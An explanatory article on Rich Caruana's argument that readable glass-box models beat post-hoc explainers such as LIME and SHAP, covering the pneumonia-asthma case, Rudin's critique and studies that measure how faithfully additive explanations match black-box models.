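# Rich Caruana's critique of post-hoc explanations such as SHAP and LIME

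## What LIME and SHAP do, and what Caruana objects to

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who spent many years at Microsoft Research working on machine learning for health care, thinks people often use them unnecessarily. He argues that anyone who trains their own model on tabular data (rows and columns, such as patient records) should train one that people can read directly, because LIME and SHAP only approximate what an unreadable model does.

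### Black boxes, glass boxes and post-hoc explanations

A prediction model takes in features, such as a patient's age or history of asthma, and outputs a number, such as the probability of death. It is a black-box model if people cannot follow how it works. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, Caruana gave two reasons why this happens. Some models are too complex, such as deep neural nets, which can have a hundred million weights. Others may be simple but secret. His example was a commercial model for predicting whether someone will commit another crime, which the courts have let its owner keep private.

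In the first case nothing is hidden. Caruana said that, given all the weights, he could "painfully, slowly" simulate the network by hand. But the weights are a poor match for how people think, so nobody would learn anything from doing so.

A glass-box model is one whose full workings a person can read. Caruana also calls such models "intelligible" or "transparent". Skeptric's *Glassbox Machine Learning* (2020), a blog summary of a keynote Caruana gave that year, counts a model as glass-box if a person can follow the steps from inputs to outputs. Decision trees and linear models qualify, at least while they stay small. A glass-box model can still be incorrect.

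A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained model behaves, using a separate method applied after training. Post-hoc methods can be global, describing the whole model, or local, describing one prediction. LIME and SHAP both start from single predictions. They don't need access to the model's internals because they work by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. Tan, Hooker and colleagues, including Caruana, point out in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) that both methods give additive explanations, which present a prediction as a sum of one contribution per feature. The journal *Machine Learning* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

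### LIME

Marco Tulio Ribeiro created LIME (the name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) as a PhD student at the University of Washington, and discussed it in Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*. Suppose a black box gives one patient a 12% risk of death and a doctor wants to know why. LIME then goes through four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient by changing feature values at random.
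2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks as the copy gets less like the real patient.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the copies and their outputs, with errors on the close copies counting most.

In symbols, the last step picks the linear model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. For each copy, F(z) is the black box's output, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) is the closeness weight. LIME also limits how many features g may use, so that a person can understand the result. The explanation is the coefficients of g, which show how much each feature, such as age or blood pressure, contributes to g's output.

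A toy example shows where the approximation comes in. Suppose the black box has a single feature and returns its square, and the case to explain has the value 3, so the output is 9. The copies are at 2, 3 and 4, with weights of ½, 1 and ½. The best straight line through the outputs 4, 9 and 16 has a slope of 6, which fairly describes how the output changes around 3. But the line's value at 3 is 9.5, so it is slightly off even for the case it explains. With copies at 0 and 6 in place of 2 and 4, and the same weights, the line would miss by 4.5. The first line is also useless far from the case, giving −8.5 at 0, where the true output is 0. The user chooses how wide to make the neighbourhood, and the explanation depends on that choice.

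LIME's creators acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2022), that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They settle for an explanation that matches the model's behaviour near the case being explained, and warn that features that matter there may not matter overall.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the features are the players, and what they share out is the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Imagine revealing a patient's features to the model one at a time and noting how far the prediction moves when each one arrives. The movement depends on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. In a slightly simplified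 form of the notation that Tan and colleagues use, the contribution of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × (F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

Here p is the number of features, and S is a set of features that excludes i. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S. F(S) is the model's prediction using only the features in S, and F(S ∪ {i}) is its prediction when feature i is added. The exclamation marks are factorials (4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The weight w(S) is the share of all possible orderings of the p features in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

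F(S) cannot be computed directly, because an ordinary model needs all its inputs to run. SHAP instead keeps the patient's real values for the features in S, fills in the rest with values from the data, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. Lundberg and Lee's version draws the filled-in values without regard to the ones it has kept, so it can create implausible patients, such as a 30-year-old with a 90-year-old's medical history. Other ways of averaging are possible.

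For example, a model might predict a 16% risk of death for patients with both a fever and low blood oxygen, and 0% for everyone else. If a quarter of patients have both, a quarter have only the fever, a quarter have only low oxygen and a quarter have neither, the average prediction is 4%. SHAP explains the prediction for a patient with both by starting from this average and revealing the two features in each order. Revealing the fever first raises the prediction from 4% to 8%, since half of the filled-in oxygen values will be low. Revealing the fever after the oxygen raises it from 8% to 16%. SHAP averages these increases of 4 and 8 percentage points, so it attributes 6 points to the fever. Low oxygen also gets 6 by the same calculation, and 4 + 6 + 6 gives the prediction of 16%.

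For a patient with a fever and normal oxygen, the same arithmetic gives the fever 2 points and the oxygen −6, which again adds up correctly to 0. So the fever gets 6 points in one patient and 2 in the other. Tan and colleagues point out that a feature's Shapley value for one case depends on the other features too, so a set of SHAP explanations is not by itself an additive model that anyone could use to make predictions. A reader who saw only "fever 6, oxygen 6" also would not learn that neither one affects the model's prediction without the other.

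The exact sum also gets out of hand quickly. With 46 features there are about 35 trillion sets S for each feature, so general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the values by querying the black box on a sample. (For models made of decision trees, faster exact algorithms exist.)

LIME and SHAP are therefore "approximate" in different ways. LIME's linear model can give a different prediction from the original model, even for the case it explains. SHAP's contributions, when computed exactly, always add up to the original model's prediction, but they don't show how the model arrived at it or what the model would predict if the patient were slightly different.

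### The pneumonia case

Caruana distrusted black boxes long before LIME and SHAP existed. In the mid-1990s, as a graduate student, he trained a neural net to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home and high-risk ones admitted. The slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) describe a dataset of 14,199 patients with 46 features each, about 11% of whom had died. The team compared a range of methods, and the neural net was the most accurate.

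A friend of Caruana's was training a rule learner, a program that produces readable if-then rules, on the same data. It produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they could see why the data showed this pattern. Caruana (2017) writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that asthmatics watch their breathing and seek care early, and that hospitals treat them at once and aggressively, sometimes in intensive care. In the podcast he put their death rate at almost half that of other patients. A model that sent asthmatics home because of this pattern would have denied them the care that lowered their death rate.

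Caruana assumed that the neural net had picked up the same pattern, and he advised against using it on patients. The team used logistic regression instead, a simpler method that was less accurate but readable.

Caruana thought he could probably correct for the asthma problem. "What really scares me," he told Microsoft Research, is what else the net had learned that was just as risky but that the rule learner had missed. Nobody would have been warned about those patterns, and high accuracy on test data would not have revealed them, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients and a model scores better by exploiting such patterns.

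Years later Caruana's group trained an accurate glass-box model on the same records and found more of these patterns. Patients with heart disease or a history of chest pain also appeared to be at lower risk, presumably for the same reason. Caruana believes the old neural net had learned these patterns too, which is a reasonable guess because they are in the data and the net was good at finding patterns.

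The asthma story alone doesn't count much against LIME and SHAP. Neither existed at the time, and running SHAP on the neural net would quite likely have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The story directly supports the view that people should look at what a model has learned before they use it on patients.

The asthma example counts against post-hoc methods only if an approximate explanation may drop a flaw that nobody thought to look for, which seems plausible to me. Local methods carry an extra risk because someone has to choose which predictions to explain, and if none of them involves a patient with asthma, the asthma effect may never come up. Explaining thousands of cases and plotting the results together would help a good deal. Caruana said in the 2017 keynote that users of glass-box models "don't have to know what to look for in advance", because they train the model and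 look at everything in it.

### What Caruana has said about the two methods

Caruana has said little on record about LIME and SHAP in his own words, although he has a reputation as a critic of both. In 2017 he wrote that researchers had made progress in opening black boxes but "still have far to go". In the 2018 podcast he discussed one post-hoc technique at length, distillation, which means training a second, readable model to imitate the outputs of the first. He called it "not a perfect technique yet" but added that it worked surprisingly well. He did not mention LIME or SHAP by name on either occasion.

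Caruana states his objection most directly on a slide from December 2020, in *Explanation & Interpretability*, where he groups LIME and SHAP together as black-box explanation methods and contrasts them with glass-box models. The first advantage he lists for glass-box models is "Exact intelligibility, not approximate as with black-box explanation methods". "Exact" here means that the reader sees the model's actual computation, so the explanation cannot differ from the model. He adds that glass-box models are quicker to debug and that people can edit them to correct errors. The same slide also lists situations in which people have to use LIME or SHAP, such as when somebody else trained the model and the data is unavailable.

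In the summary of his May 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana warns that "Without intelligibility and explanation you're flying blind". He is criticizing people who deploy a model on the strength of its test accuracy, not LIME or SHAP, which the slides do not mention. Explanation is one of the things he wants these people to have. The abstract for a 2023 talk with the same title, in BigInsight's *Explaining AI seminar*, similarly describes case studies in which glass-box models revealed patterns that would have made a black box risky to deploy.

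BigInsight introduced Caruana in 2023 as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research. He may have taken on something new since then. An August 2025 episode of the podcast *Explainable Medical AI* (Arsentyev, 2025) has a chapter titled "Intelligible.ai: A Startup Journey".

Caruana's practice is also milder than his reputation. He helped develop InterpretML, a free software package that offers both glass-box models and techniques for explaining black boxes, including LIME (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019, *InterpretML*). Microsoft's announcement of the package, *Creating AI glass boxes*, recommends checking whether different methods give consistent explanations to judge how far to trust them. Caruana would be unlikely to distribute LIME if he thought it worthless, so he seems to regard LIME and SHAP as reasonable when there is no choice, but a poor substitute for a readable model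 when one is available.

### Rudin's harsher version

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes much further. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, a preprint that became a much-discussed journal article in 2019, Rudin (2018) writes that explanations "are often not reliable, and can be misleading". Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would be equivalent to the black box, and nobody would need the original. Any useful explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and since users cannot tell which 10%, Rudin concludes that they cannot trust the explanation or the model.

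LIME's creators accept nearly the same premise, as the passage on local faithfulness shows, but disagree with Rudin about what follows from it. Rudin's conclusion seems right for a parole hearing, where one wrong explanation can keep a person in prison, but too strong for an engineer hunting for bugs, who can check each lead and would welcome hints that are right nine times in ten.

Rudin's second argument is that an explanation can match a model's predictions while giving the wrong reasons for them. Criminal history and age correlate with race in the US data, so a second model could imitate a crime-prediction model quite well with a rule about race, even if the original never used race. A judge who relied on that rule would be badly misinformed about how the original works. This is a serious problem for imitation models in general, but less so for SHAP in the form described above. If the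 black box doesn't use a feature, changing that feature never changes the prediction, so its Shapley value is exactly zero.

Rudin argues that black boxes are mostly unnecessary. In an August interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity, and why we don't need black boxes*, she says the data behind loan, crime and many health predictions is too noisy to support a complicated model, so simple ones do as well. Caruana agrees with much of this. In his 2022 slides, he calls the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility "No Longer True for Tabular Data".

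In the paper Caruana co-wrote, Tan and colleagues neither endorse nor reject Rudin's position on whether explanations mislead, citing it as "one viewpoint in the community". They do mention a result that favours it. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that someone can deliberately build a biased model for which post-hoc methods return innocent-looking explanations. But the problem Tan and colleagues study can arise without bad intent. One black box can have several additive explanations that look different, and a user then has to decide which to believe.

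## Why one black-box model can have several additive explanations

An additive explanation works well if the model itself adds up separate effects and its features vary independently of one another. Tan and colleagues describe two situations in which it doesn't, because there is more than one way to divide the model's output among its features. The model may contain an interaction, a part of its output that depends jointly on two or more features and can't be reproduced by any sum of one-feature effects. Or the features may be correlated, in which case several different sums can fit the data about equally well.

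### Sharing out an interaction

Consider a model with two yes/no features, x1 and x2. Each is 1 half the time, independently of the other, and the model predicts

F = 4 × x1 × x2

The output is 4 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. (This is the earlier model of fever and low blood oxygen on a different scale.)

How much does x1 contribute by itself? The formula has no term for x1 alone, so "nothing" is a defensible answer. But a longer formula gives exactly the same output in all four cases:

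F = 1 + (2·x1 − 1) + (2·x2 − 1) + (2·x1 − 1)(2·x2 − 1)

Here x1 has its own term, which is +1 when x1 is 1 and −1 when x1 is 0. Both formulas describe the same function, so no test of the model's behaviour could settle which is right. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019), Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, including Caruana, prefer the longer formula, which puts as much as possible into the one-feature terms and leaves in the interaction only what those terms cannot express.

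Tan and colleagues define two reference points for a model that someone has written as a constant, plus one-feature terms e(i), plus pairwise terms e(i, j):

Main effect of feature i = e(i)

Total effect of feature i = e(i) + the sum of e(i, j) over all other features j

They then summarise each effect by its average or its variance. The main effect leaves out every interaction, while the total effect counts each interaction in full for every feature involved. In the example, F has a variance of 3, and the three varying terms in the longer formula each have a variance of 1. The two main effects therefore add up to 2, less than the variance of F, and the two total effects add up to 4.

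SHAP and distillation fall between these extremes. SHAP splits each interaction equally among its features. The interaction term in the longer formula is +1 when x1 and x2 match and −1 when they differ. When x1 = 1, SHAP therefore gives x1 a credit of 1 + ½ = 1.5 if x2 is also 1, and 1 − ½ = 0.5 if x2 is 0.

Distillation into an additive model works differently. It looks for the constant h(0) and the curves h(i), one per feature, that make the average of this squared error as small as possible:

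(F − h(0) − Σ h(i))²

The curves include whatever part of the interaction a sum of single-feature effects can reproduce, and they omit the rest. In the example, the best additive summary is 1, plus or minus 1 for x1, plus or minus 1 for x2.

| x1 | x2 | F | SHAP credit for x1 | SHAP credit for x2 | Best additive summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
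| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

As in the fever example, the SHAP credits and the average prediction add up to F, but the credit for x1 = 1 changes with x2. The additive summary has a fixed credit for x1 = 1, but it is wrong by 1 in all four cases. Averaging the SHAP credits into a single curve doesn't avoid this error, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is +1, the same as in the distilled curve.

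The lost part can matter a lot. Suppose another model outputs 4 when at least one feature is 1. Its best additive curves are also +1 and −1 for each feature, and only the constant differs. A doctor who saw only the curves could not tell whether two risk factors are dangerous only together or whether one is enough.

### Partial dependence and correlated features

Partial dependence is the model's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value z in every case:

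PD(z) = (1/n) × Σ F(case j with feature i changed to z)

The sum runs over all n cases in the data. A related method, confusingly called the marginal plot, leaves the cases unchanged and averages the model's predictions over only those in which feature i equals z.

When the features are independent, both methods show the example's output rising by 2 when x1 goes from 0 to 1. Now suppose that x1 and x2 agree 80% of the time, though each is still 1 in half of the cases. The two methods then give different results for the same model and data. Partial dependence sets x1 to 1 in every case. Half of the cases have x2 = 1, so the average output is still 2, and the rise from x1 = 0 is 2. The marginal plot uses only the cases where x1 is 1. In 80% of those, x2 is also 1, so the average output is 3.2 and the rise is 3.2.

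The better number depends on what the user wants to know. Partial dependence shows how the model's output changes when only x1 changes, but it requires running the model on combinations of features that may be rare or impossible in reality. The marginal plot uses only real cases, but it attributes some of x2's effect to x1. Tan and colleagues note that partial dependence recovers the components of an additive model, whereas marginal plots do so only if the features are independent. This favours partial dependence for someone trying to find out how a model works.

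A distilled additive model also shows a rise of 2 here, but the correlation makes its errors uneven. The fit gives more weight to common cases, so the model is off by only 0.4 when the features match but by 1.6 for the less common patients whose features don't.

The data affect partial dependence too. If the features were independent but x2 equaled 1 in 90% of cases, the rise would be 3.6 instead of 2, even though the model was unchanged. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that people should specify the data distribution before they interpret effects. Two hospitals could run the same model and get different curves because they treat different patients.

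Correlated features can allow several additive explanations even when the model has no interactions. If features x1 and x2 were always equal, the formulas x1 + x2 and 2·x1 would give identical predictions for every real case. Querying the black box with unequal values would distinguish the formulas, but such cases never occur.

### The experiments with known answers

Tan and colleagues invented a function of ten features, two of which had no effect. They simulated 50,000 cases, drawing each feature independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1, and trained a neural net on them. They then explained the net with partial dependence, averaged SHAP values and a distilled additive model.

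The feature x4 appears in this function twice. It has a term of its own, exp(−2·x4²), which is its main effect. It also appears in an interaction with x3, |x3| raised to the power 2|x4|, which averages 1/(2|x4| + 1) over all values of x3. The total effect is therefore

exp(−2·x4²) + 1/(2|x4| + 1)

Between x4 = 0 and x4 = 1, the main effect falls from 1 to about 0.14, while the total effect falls from 2 to about 0.47. x4 therefore matters nearly twice as much when measured by its total effect.

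All three methods included part of the interactions in their curves. For x3, x4 and x5, the curves resembled the total effects more than the main effects, and averaged SHAP came closest to the total effects. Tan and colleagues write that each method allocated the interactions slightly differently, that "all allocations are valid", and that nobody can quantify which is better.

The function also contained the interaction x1 × x2, which was not visible in any of the curves. It can change the output by up to 1 in either direction, but for any fixed x1 the positive and negative values of x2 cancel out.

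The methods gave similar results in this test, as expected. When features are independent, partial dependence, averaged SHAP and the best additive fit all give the same curve in theory, apart from a constant. The small differences must come mostly from estimation, such as the jagged curves that tree-based models produce. The experiment shows that the choice between main and total effects matters, but it is weak evidence that the three methods divide interactions among features by different rules.

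Tan and colleagues cite a genetics simulation with more substantial disagreement. Several importance measures, including SHAP, identified the genes with the largest independent effects but gave different results for genes involved in interactions.

In another test, Tan and colleagues removed the interactions from their function and trained two neural nets of different sizes on it. Partial dependence and distillation gave similar curves for each net, and the curves for the larger net differed visibly from those for the smaller one, so the explanations reflected real differences between the models.

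Tan and colleagues used real bike-rental data to test the effect of correlated features. The data had 12 features, such as season, humidity and temperature. Another feature, "feeling temperature", has a correlation of 0.988 with actual temperature. They doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, left all the features unchanged, retrained the neural net and distilled it again. A bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and feeling temperature, though ideally it would have appeared only in the temperature curve.

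The explanation's two bumps may describe the net accurately, because the two features are so similar that the net itself may have used both to predict the extra rentals. But a reader who took the second bump as a separate finding about feeling temperature would be wrong about the data, since Tan and colleagues had created the extra rentals by changing the labels according to temperature alone.

### When SHAP recovers the model's own curves

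SHAP avoids these problems for one class of models, generalized additive models (GAMs), which predict by adding up one curve per feature. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that SHAP can recover these curves. Each SHAP value then equals the height of that feature's curve, measured from the curve's average.

The result holds only if the GAM has no interactions, the SHAP values are exact, and SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the ones it has kept, as the usual version does. Under these conditions, the features can be correlated in any way. The alternative version of SHAP, which fills in values that are typical given the known ones, recovers the curves only if the features are independent.

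Bordt and von Luxburg show why with the model x1 + x2, where both features average 0 and have a correlation of ρ. The usual version gives x1 a credit of exactly x1. The alternative version gives it

(1 + ρ/2)·x1 − (ρ/2)·x2

When x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8, the credit for x1 is 1.4·x1 − 0.4·x2, which depends on x2 even though the model only adds the two.

They also tried the usual version of SHAP on a GAM they had trained with InterpretML, the package Caruana helped develop. They used the standard approximation rather than exact values, and the results almost exactly matched the model's curve for the feature they plotted.

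For models with interactions, Bordt and von Luxburg derive the general rule behind the equal split. Here f(i) is the feature's own term, and each larger term is an interaction that includes it:

SHAP value of i = f(i) + ½ × (pairwise terms) + ⅓ × (three-way terms) + …

Once SHAP has added these pieces together, nobody can recover them from the total. A feature can get zero credit because its interactions cancel out. In the worked example, the model predicts 4 when x1 = x2 = 1, and SHAP credits each feature with 1.5. An additive model that starts from 1, adds 1.5 for each feature equal to 1 and subtracts 1.5 for each feature equal to 0 has the same prediction and credits for that case. If x2 changes to 0, the original model's prediction drops to 0, while the additive model's drops to 1.

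Bordt and von Luxburg extend SHAP so that it also gives credit to pairs or larger groups of features, which lets it recover GAMs with interactions. But the explanations get long. The 46 features of the pneumonia data would allow 1,035 pairs, before counting larger groups. Bordt and von Luxburg don't claim that SHAP suits every model.

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) prove that the version of SHAP that respects correlations is fully reliable only when there are no interactions. Their definition of interactions includes correlated features that carry overlapping information. They use SHAP's link with GAMs to suggest a practical check, which is to train a GAM on the same data as the black box. If the GAM easily matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, users can generally trust SHAP. Otherwise, they should be wary.

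Checking whether a GAM reproduces the black box's predictions seems safer than comparing accuracy, since two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual cases. The test also creates a problem for SHAP's defenders, because a GAM that passes it is a readable model that does about as well as the black box, and Caruana would presumably recommend using it instead.

### How much one explanation can reveal

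Even for an additive model, a SHAP explanation of one case gives only one point on each feature's curve. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues, including Bordt and von Luxburg, ask what a user can learn about a model from such an explanation.

Their definition starts from what the user already knows, which they represent as a class of functions that the model might be. The user first sees the model's prediction for one case, which leaves a set P of functions that make the same prediction. The user then sees the explanation, which leaves a smaller set E of functions that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if

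R(E) < R(P)

R is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of functions is. To calculate it, one draws n random cases, labels each +1 or −1 by coin flip, and finds the function in the set that best matches the labels. R is the average match over many such draws. If the set can match any random labels, a function in it could still behave in almost any way on new cases. An explanation that leaves R unchanged hasn't narrowed down the model's behaviour by this measure, even if it has ruled out some functions.

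For example, suppose the user knows that the model is linear. An explanation that gives the model's slopes at one point is then highly informative, because those slopes and the prediction at that point determine the whole function. If the user knows only that the model is smooth, the same slopes are uninformative, because they could change sharply just beyond that point. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximation of an explanation that gives slopes.

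Their main result for SHAP concerns decision trees, which predict by applying a series of tests to the features. If the tree can have any depth, a SHAP explanation is never informative, for any tree or case. If the user knows a limit on the depth, SHAP is informative when n is large enough.

The proof for deep trees uses the fact that a patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average prediction and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the patient. With continuous measurements, other patients essentially never share an exact value. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each of them in a tiny region and assign any prediction there without changing the first patient's explanation.

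The same holds for GAMs whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. This is consistent with Bordt and von Luxburg's earlier theorem, though the two seem to conflict. SHAP correctly reports the height of each curve at the patient's own values, but if a curve can jump without limit, its height at age 70 implies nothing about its height at 71.

The theorem is a strong argument against the claim that SHAP can explain any model, but we can conclude much less from it about a particular trained model. Developers often know how deep their trees are, in which case SHAP is informative under the theorem, though the theorem doesn't establish how informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the amount of information remains future work. The proof also assumes continuous features, so it does not directly cover yes/no features such as a history of asthma, which many patients share.

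Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that collecting more explanations does not help if each one is uninformative. They prove that SHAP values become informative when they come with a sufficiently tight guarantee that the explanation stays nearly the same for similar cases.

Günther and colleagues also show that stable SHAP values can still mislead, using a model that predicts heart disease. For one patient and the 50 most similar patients, the SHAP values for age rose steadily with age. Yet when the researchers increased only this patient's age, the predicted risk went down, whereas a doctor looking at the SHAP values would naturally expect it to go up. The SHAP values for other features can also change with age, and a plot for age alone leaves those changes out.

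Their remedy is to vary the age of each patient in the group and draw the largest and smallest resulting changes in prediction as a band around the SHAP plot. If the band is wide, the doctor should not read the plot as the effect of age. An additive model needs no band, because its SHAP plot matches the change in prediction exactly.

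## How accurate the explanations are in tests, and how people use them

One way to test an additive explanation is to use it as a model. For each new case, the tester adds up the contributions and compares the total with either the true outcome or the black box's prediction. If y is the true outcome, F is the black box's prediction and G is the explanation's total, the two errors are

Accuracy error = √(average of (y − G)²)

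Fidelity error = √(average of (F − G)²)

Both are root mean squared errors (RMSE), so lower is better. Suppose people rent 100 bikes in an hour, the black box predicts 110 and the explanation adds up to 90. The explanation is as accurate as the black box, since both miss the true count by 10. But it differs from the black box's prediction by 20, which is the error that matters to someone who wants to know what the black box does.

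Tan and colleagues scored explanations on their accuracy, following a suggestion by SHAP's inventors to treat an explanation as a model itself. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model it explains. In Tan and colleagues' simulation without interactions, the larger neural net had an error of 0.14 and its distilled explanation had an error of 0.12. The explanation must have smoothed away some of the net's mistakes, which a person checking the net would want to see.

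An explanation that is much less accurate than the black box can't be reproducing it closely, because the explanation's fidelity error is at least as large as the gap between its accuracy error and the black box's.

### The five-dataset comparison

Tan and colleagues trained a neural net on each of five datasets of about 10,000 to 42,500 cases and explained each net in several ways. For SHAP, they built their own global curves by averaging the SHAP values of all cases with the same feature value.

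Three of the datasets have yes/no outcomes. Models on these are scored by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 50 and a perfect model gets 100.

| | Bike rentals (RMSE) | Loans (RMSE) | Magic telescope (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO credit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural net | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
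| SHAP-based curves | 1.02 | 5.10 | 88.98 | 82.31 | 79.36 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 | 82.78 | 82.15 | 79.47 |
| Distilled linear model | 1.39 | 3.45 | 86.91 | 82.06 | 79.16 |
| Distilled curves | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| Distilled curves with pairwise terms | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.75 | 82.23 | 79.44 |

On bike rentals, all three sets of curves had an error of about 1.0. Distillation searches for the best curves and still only reached 0.98, so most of the lost accuracy seems to come from leaving out interactions between features. That makes sense because rush hour only happens on working days. Adding pairwise terms cut the error to 0.60.

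On the loan data, by contrast, most of the SHAP-based curves' error came from how the curves were made. Their error was 5.10, worse than the distilled linear model's, even though additive curves with an error of 2.35 were available. Since the net's own error was 1.91, the SHAP-based curves must have differed from the net's predictions by an RMSE of at least 3.19.

On the pneumonia and FICO data, the gaps were small, with every explanation in the table within about 0.2 points of the net. These are the two smallest datasets and have the most features, and Tan and colleagues suggest that complex models easily overfit such data. A distilled decision tree, which can represent interactions, did worse than the linear model on both. The similar scores suggest that the net's complexity added little accuracy on the pneumonia data, but they don't prove that the curves match the net's prediction for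 each patient.

SHAP's poor results, errors of 1.02 on bike rentals and 5.10 on loans, are for averaged curves, an adaptation that Tan and colleagues chose. It would be wrong to quote them as the error of SHAP in its normal use. When the group scored the individual SHAP values instead, the errors were 0.37 and 1.99, about as good as the net's 0.38 and 1.91. Tan and colleagues, who include Caruana, write that such methods "excel at local explanations and should be used for those", and recommend distillation for global ones.

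The good local scores are less impressive than they look. SHAP values always add up to the black box's prediction, so their total has to be about as accurate as the black box. Made-up contributions with the same totals would score just as well, so the score doesn't show whether SHAP divided the total sensibly among the features. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) warn against a related test for this reason in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*.

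Averaging SHAP values, as Tan and colleagues do, is common. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) point out that many common tools rank features for a whole model by averaging the absolute sizes of local scores, although local methods were not designed to give a global view. They call the results "makeshift". Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, co-wrote the paper.

### Comparing explanations with a known answer

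Another kind of test checks whether an explainer can recover the workings of a model that researchers already understand. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) compared the feature contributions reported by several explainers with the true ones. SHAP was the most accurate overall, but every explainer became less accurate as the models gained more features and interactions.

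A September 2026 paper ran a similar test on real data. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a US health survey with 442,067 respondents to predict who had ever had a heart attack. One of their models was an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the kind of GAM that Caruana's group developed, which can also include pairwise terms. Because an EBM is a glass box, the researchers could calculate exactly how important each feature was to it. They then ran LIME and KernelSHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP, on the same EBM and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

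τ = (pairs of features in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. KernelSHAP scored 0.72 with 25 explanation samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME levelled off at about 0.63, even with more samples. Assuming there were no ties, LIME ordered about 81% of pairs correctly and KernelSHAP, at its best, more than 93%.

The researchers also compared LIME's ten most important features with the true top ten. The number of features on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, was 0.45. Bin Tareaf and colleagues describe this as getting roughly half of the top ten wrong, but two lists of ten with that overlap share about six features, so LIME got about four wrong.

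This test covers one model on one survey, and it uses local methods to produce a global ranking. The EBM also includes pairwise terms, and because of how SHAP splits interactions, even exact SHAP values might produce a somewhat different ranking. Still, LIME would be a poor way for a user to find out which features matter most in this case, and collecting more explanations wouldn't help.

The paper also reports a τ of 0.88 for a version of SHAP run on XGBoost, a different model made up of many decision trees. That figure is harder to interpret because XGBoost may itself rank the features differently from the EBM.

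### Rebuilding the black box from its explanation

Selbæk and Hammer, also writing in September 2026, tried to reconstruct black boxes from their explanations. For SHAP and LIME, they grouped the cases into 20 bins by the value of a feature, averaged that feature's contributions in each bin and joined the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they added up the heights of the curves at the case's feature values. They fitted only the overall level, so that a good score would reflect the explanation and not a second model.

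They measured fidelity by

R² = 1 − (average of (F − G)²) / (variance of F)

A perfect reconstruction of a black box's predictions scores 1, and always guessing the average prediction scores 0. Across 13 real datasets and four types of black box, SHAP averaged 0.80, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. The SHAP curves therefore failed to account for about a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, and the LIME curves for nearly half. When the researchers shuffled the values within each curve, every method scored below 0, so the scores depend on what the explanations contain.

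LIME's score is low partly because its fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients, so its curves can have roughly the right shape but understate the size of the effects. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve to fit the black box, LIME's score rose to 0.76, while SHAP's rose less, to 0.82.

SHAP's lead over partial dependence depends on correlated features. In simulations with independent features, where partial dependence is provably the best additive summary, SHAP did slightly worse. On real data, SHAP did better than partial dependence on 12 of 13 datasets. Selbæk and Hammer dropped the Magic telescope data because partial dependence failed so badly there for one model that the result dominated the averages. Tan and colleagues found that partial dependence did better than SHAP on loan data.

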